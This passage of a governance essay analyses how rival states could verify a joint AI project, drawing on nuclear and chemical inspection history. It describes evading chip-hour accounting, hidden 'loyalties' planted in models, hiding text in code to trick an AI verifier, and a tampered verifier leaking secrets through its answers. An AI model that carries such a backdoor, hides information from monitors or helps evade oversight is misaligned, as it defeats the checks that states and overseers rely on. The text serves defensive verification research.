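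A second exercise, in December 2010, went much worse. This time Britain hosted, at its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and its team had instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help. The hosts withheld the building plans and described the facility ambiguously. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the Norwegians left with an incomplete understanding of the facility and could not work out how someone might smuggle material out. The two countries were friendly and shared an interest in success. If A's officials were equally guarded, B and C might learn very little, even if A had nothing to hide. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants' confidence was also easily disrupted in an American-British exercise of 2010 and 2011.

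By 2015 the barrier had measured real plutonium, but the two governments still described it as a research tool. They also distinguished trust from confidence. States that trust each other very little may still be confident that they would detect a breach, and rivals in a joint AI project would need that confidence.

### When a state refuses inspectors

Nationality can also restrict who does the checking. Under the chemical weapons rules, nobody from the state that requested a challenge inspection, or from the state being inspected, may join the team. This is sensible in a treaty with more than 190 members. But in a project with three, if B asked for an inspection of A, every inspector would have to come from C or from outside the project, and A would need to win over only C.

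The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns to that state, and the state can withdraw that consent. Iran did so in September 2023. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) acknowledged that the rules formally permitted this but said Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors there.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) quotes the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation as saying that the barred inspectors came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors". Grossi called it "extreme and unjustified" to link inspectors to what their governments had said. A diplomat cited in VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023) said there were eight, all French or German. More than 100 other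 inspectors could still work in Iran, but only one was an expert on uranium enrichment. Dawn (2023) reported that the team already had no American or British inspectors.

Shortly before this, Iran had also removed a Russian expert. In January he had noticed that Iran had subtly changed a group of centrifuges without reporting it. The change had raised enrichment to 83.7%, close to weapons grade. He reported what he saw even though Russia was on far better terms with Iran than France or Germany was.

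A could do the same to a joint AI project. Few people can audit a leading training run, and most of them come from a small number of countries, so A might cripple the inspections by rejecting half a dozen inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* offer a partial remedy. A state may object to an inspector at any time, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone from the inspection team. The project could also require A to accept a minimum number of qualified inspectors from B and from C.

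A host can also refuse all inspectors. In June 2026 Iran said it had no plans to let the IAEA inspect the sites that the United States and Israel had bombed the year before, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026). In November it was still rejecting unlimited inspections, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

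### Accounting for computing

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the nuclear agency's tools one by one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements between states. Its assumptions about the technology and the politics are deliberately pessimistic, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report.

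The most developed idea is to account for the time that AI chips spend working, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes how this could work:

1. Inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to show whether anyone adds or removes any.
2. The operator keeps a registry of every job the chips do.
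3. Verifiers repeat some of the jobs in another data centre that both sides trust. They learn only whether the results match the registry.
4. The operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

States could prepare by telling one another where their main data centres are, as *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends.

Suppose A's half of the project has 50,000 chips, which provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A secretly uses a tenth of those hours to train a model of its own and disguises the work as 100 ordinary jobs in a registry of 1,000 entries of equal size. If the verifiers repeat 20 random entries, they have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false one.

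A could instead spread the secret run over ten months, so that only 1% of each month's entries were false. Each monthly check would then have an 18% chance of detecting the run. All ten together would have about an 87% chance, but they might not detect it until it was nearly finished.

Delay becomes more dangerous as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between two rival countries. As their computing power grows during the pause, a secret effort needs less time to reach the most advanced models, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In one example, the agreement can hold for only 18.9 months. A joint project that keeps buying chips would likewise need to check its registry more often.

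Repeating the jobs is the hardest part, because the verifiers' computers need A's code. This requires A to believe that the trusted data centre cannot leak the code, and B and C to believe that A has not tampered with the results, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Some checks require no access to the code. Inspectors could limit the connections between small groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that each group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Existing network equipment could probably do this. But the limits would suit only the chips that serve the finished model, since the project needs the rest for training. Measuring the chips' electricity use is also less intrusive, but A could disguise a secret training run as ordinary use by slowing it down by 20%.

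None of this would detect training on chips that the inspectors had never counted, such as those in a ministry's own laboratory.

### Fingerprints and interviews

Verifiers can also use a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. If B and C record the hash at the end of training and again when the model is tested and deployed, they can tell whether A has given the testers one model and the public another. They can do this without seeing any weights, provided they trust the machine that calculates the hash. Confidential computing is meant to provide that trust, though it may not withstand a state that can open the chips.

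A hash has the same limitation as the glitter on the seals. It can show that the model being tested is the model being used, but not that A trained it honestly.

Inspectors could learn things from interviews that are not in any file. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors may interview anyone at a site, but representatives of the host state must be present and can object to questions. An engineer from A would be unlikely to expose A in front of its officials. Scher and Thiergart propose private interviews and asylum, which would make it easier for people to speak and could reveal any kind of breach that someone on the team knew about.

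### An AI system that reads the secrets

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that states could jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that would examine one side's secret work and report only an agreed result. It would be a much more flexible information barrier than a radiation detector, which can check only one thing about one kind of material. The AI system could read thousands of training examples and look for a pattern.

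In the three-state project, the states could agree on a fixed list of questions, such as whether any training example rewards the model for favouring one member state. A would then load its code and data onto an isolated machine, and repeating part of the training would confirm that this code and data produced the model. The AI system would read them and answer yes or no to each question, and the machine would then erase everything.

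B and C would have to trust the system to find a problem and report it. If A had trained the system, it might overlook changes that benefited A. Even if A had not trained it, A's engineers could hide text in the code that tricked it into answering no.

A would need to trust the checking system not to leak information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a system that B had tampered with could encode a valuable training setting in its answers. A would therefore want the questions to be few and fixed in advance.

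British and Norwegian inspectors could take a module out of their device and examine it, but nobody can yet examine an AI model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden loyalty. The states would therefore have to rule out a hidden loyalty in the verifier, which is the same problem they wanted to use it to solve for the model.

To get round this, each state might supply its own system. All three would read the code on the same isolated machine, and people would investigate if any of them answered yes. If A corrupted its own system, the other two could still raise an alarm. But if each system had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, about 14% of checks would produce at least one false alarm, and A would still have to trust the machine.

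In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this kind of system was one to four years away. AI systems already review code at Anthropic, so their ability to read it is probably a smaller obstacle now than getting the states to trust them.

### What B and C would catch

Suppose A keeps its closed team of 25, and the six custodians from all three states still look after the stored weights. A might train a model without reporting it, copy the shared model, or train a hidden loyalty into it.

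| Method | Unreported training run | Copied model | Hidden loyalty | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Only if A adds or moves chips | No | No | Yes |
| Registry, with some jobs repeated | Probably, if it is large and on counted chips | Only if A runs the copy on counted chips | No | No, it needs a trusted data centre |
| Hashes | No | No | No, but they show that the testers have the right model | Nearly, but perhaps not against a state |
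| Interviews and whistleblowers | If someone talks | If someone talks | If someone talks | Yes |
| Jointly trusted AI system | Perhaps, from the registry and code | No | Perhaps | No |

B and C would have the best chance of catching an unreported training run, because it takes so much computing. A copied model is harder to catch, because copying takes very little computing and leaves nothing missing from an inventory. The best protection is to stop the weights from leaving, with mixed custodians and a slow connection to the outside. The project would also have to search people on their way out. The inspectors would need to search the host's own staff, whereas Torland searched the inspectors.

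After copying the model, A would still need chips to run it on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a state wanting to automate forbidden research would usually need both a capable model's weights and unmonitored chips. B and C therefore have a reason to count A's chips outside the project as well as inside it.

They would probably miss the hidden loyalty. A's registry could be perfectly accurate, and repeating the jobs would reproduce the bias. Scher and Thiergart warn that current tests cannot reliably assess what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. If one question in 100,000 triggered the bias, 10,000 random test questions would have about a 10% chance of including one. A million questions almost certainly would, but the testers would still have to recognise that the advice was slightly worse than it should be.

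### The cost compared with foreign colleagues

Placing foreign engineers in A's team would be much cheaper than checking its work with separate chips and inspectors. Checking 2% of the jobs on A's 50,000 chips would take about 1,000 chips in a building that all three states trusted. Keeping four inspectors on duty day and night would take about 20 people, or €10 million a year at the European plan's average cost per person. Two senior engineers, one each from B and C, would together cost about €1 million a year and would also help to build the model.

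Those two engineers would also have the best chance of finding the hidden loyalty. If the earlier estimate of 36% for two senior engineers applied here, and outside tests had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the combined chance would be 42%.

The drawback for A is that both engineers would learn its methods. If B and C each had a 10% chance per year of ordering their engineer to report those methods, A would face a 19% annual risk of a leak. Gan finds that cooperation can last only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. If A counts its lost secrets as part of that cost, two foreign engineers could cost it more than a large team of inspectors.

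For now, A cannot avoid this drawback entirely by choosing technical checks. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of development. Until then, giving inspectors physical access can often make up for the missing technology, but A set up the closed team to limit access.

A could compromise by letting one reviewer from B and one from C read the code in a guarded room, under Torland's rules on phones and notes. The reviewers could not take the code with them, but they could remember a method short enough to describe in a sentence.
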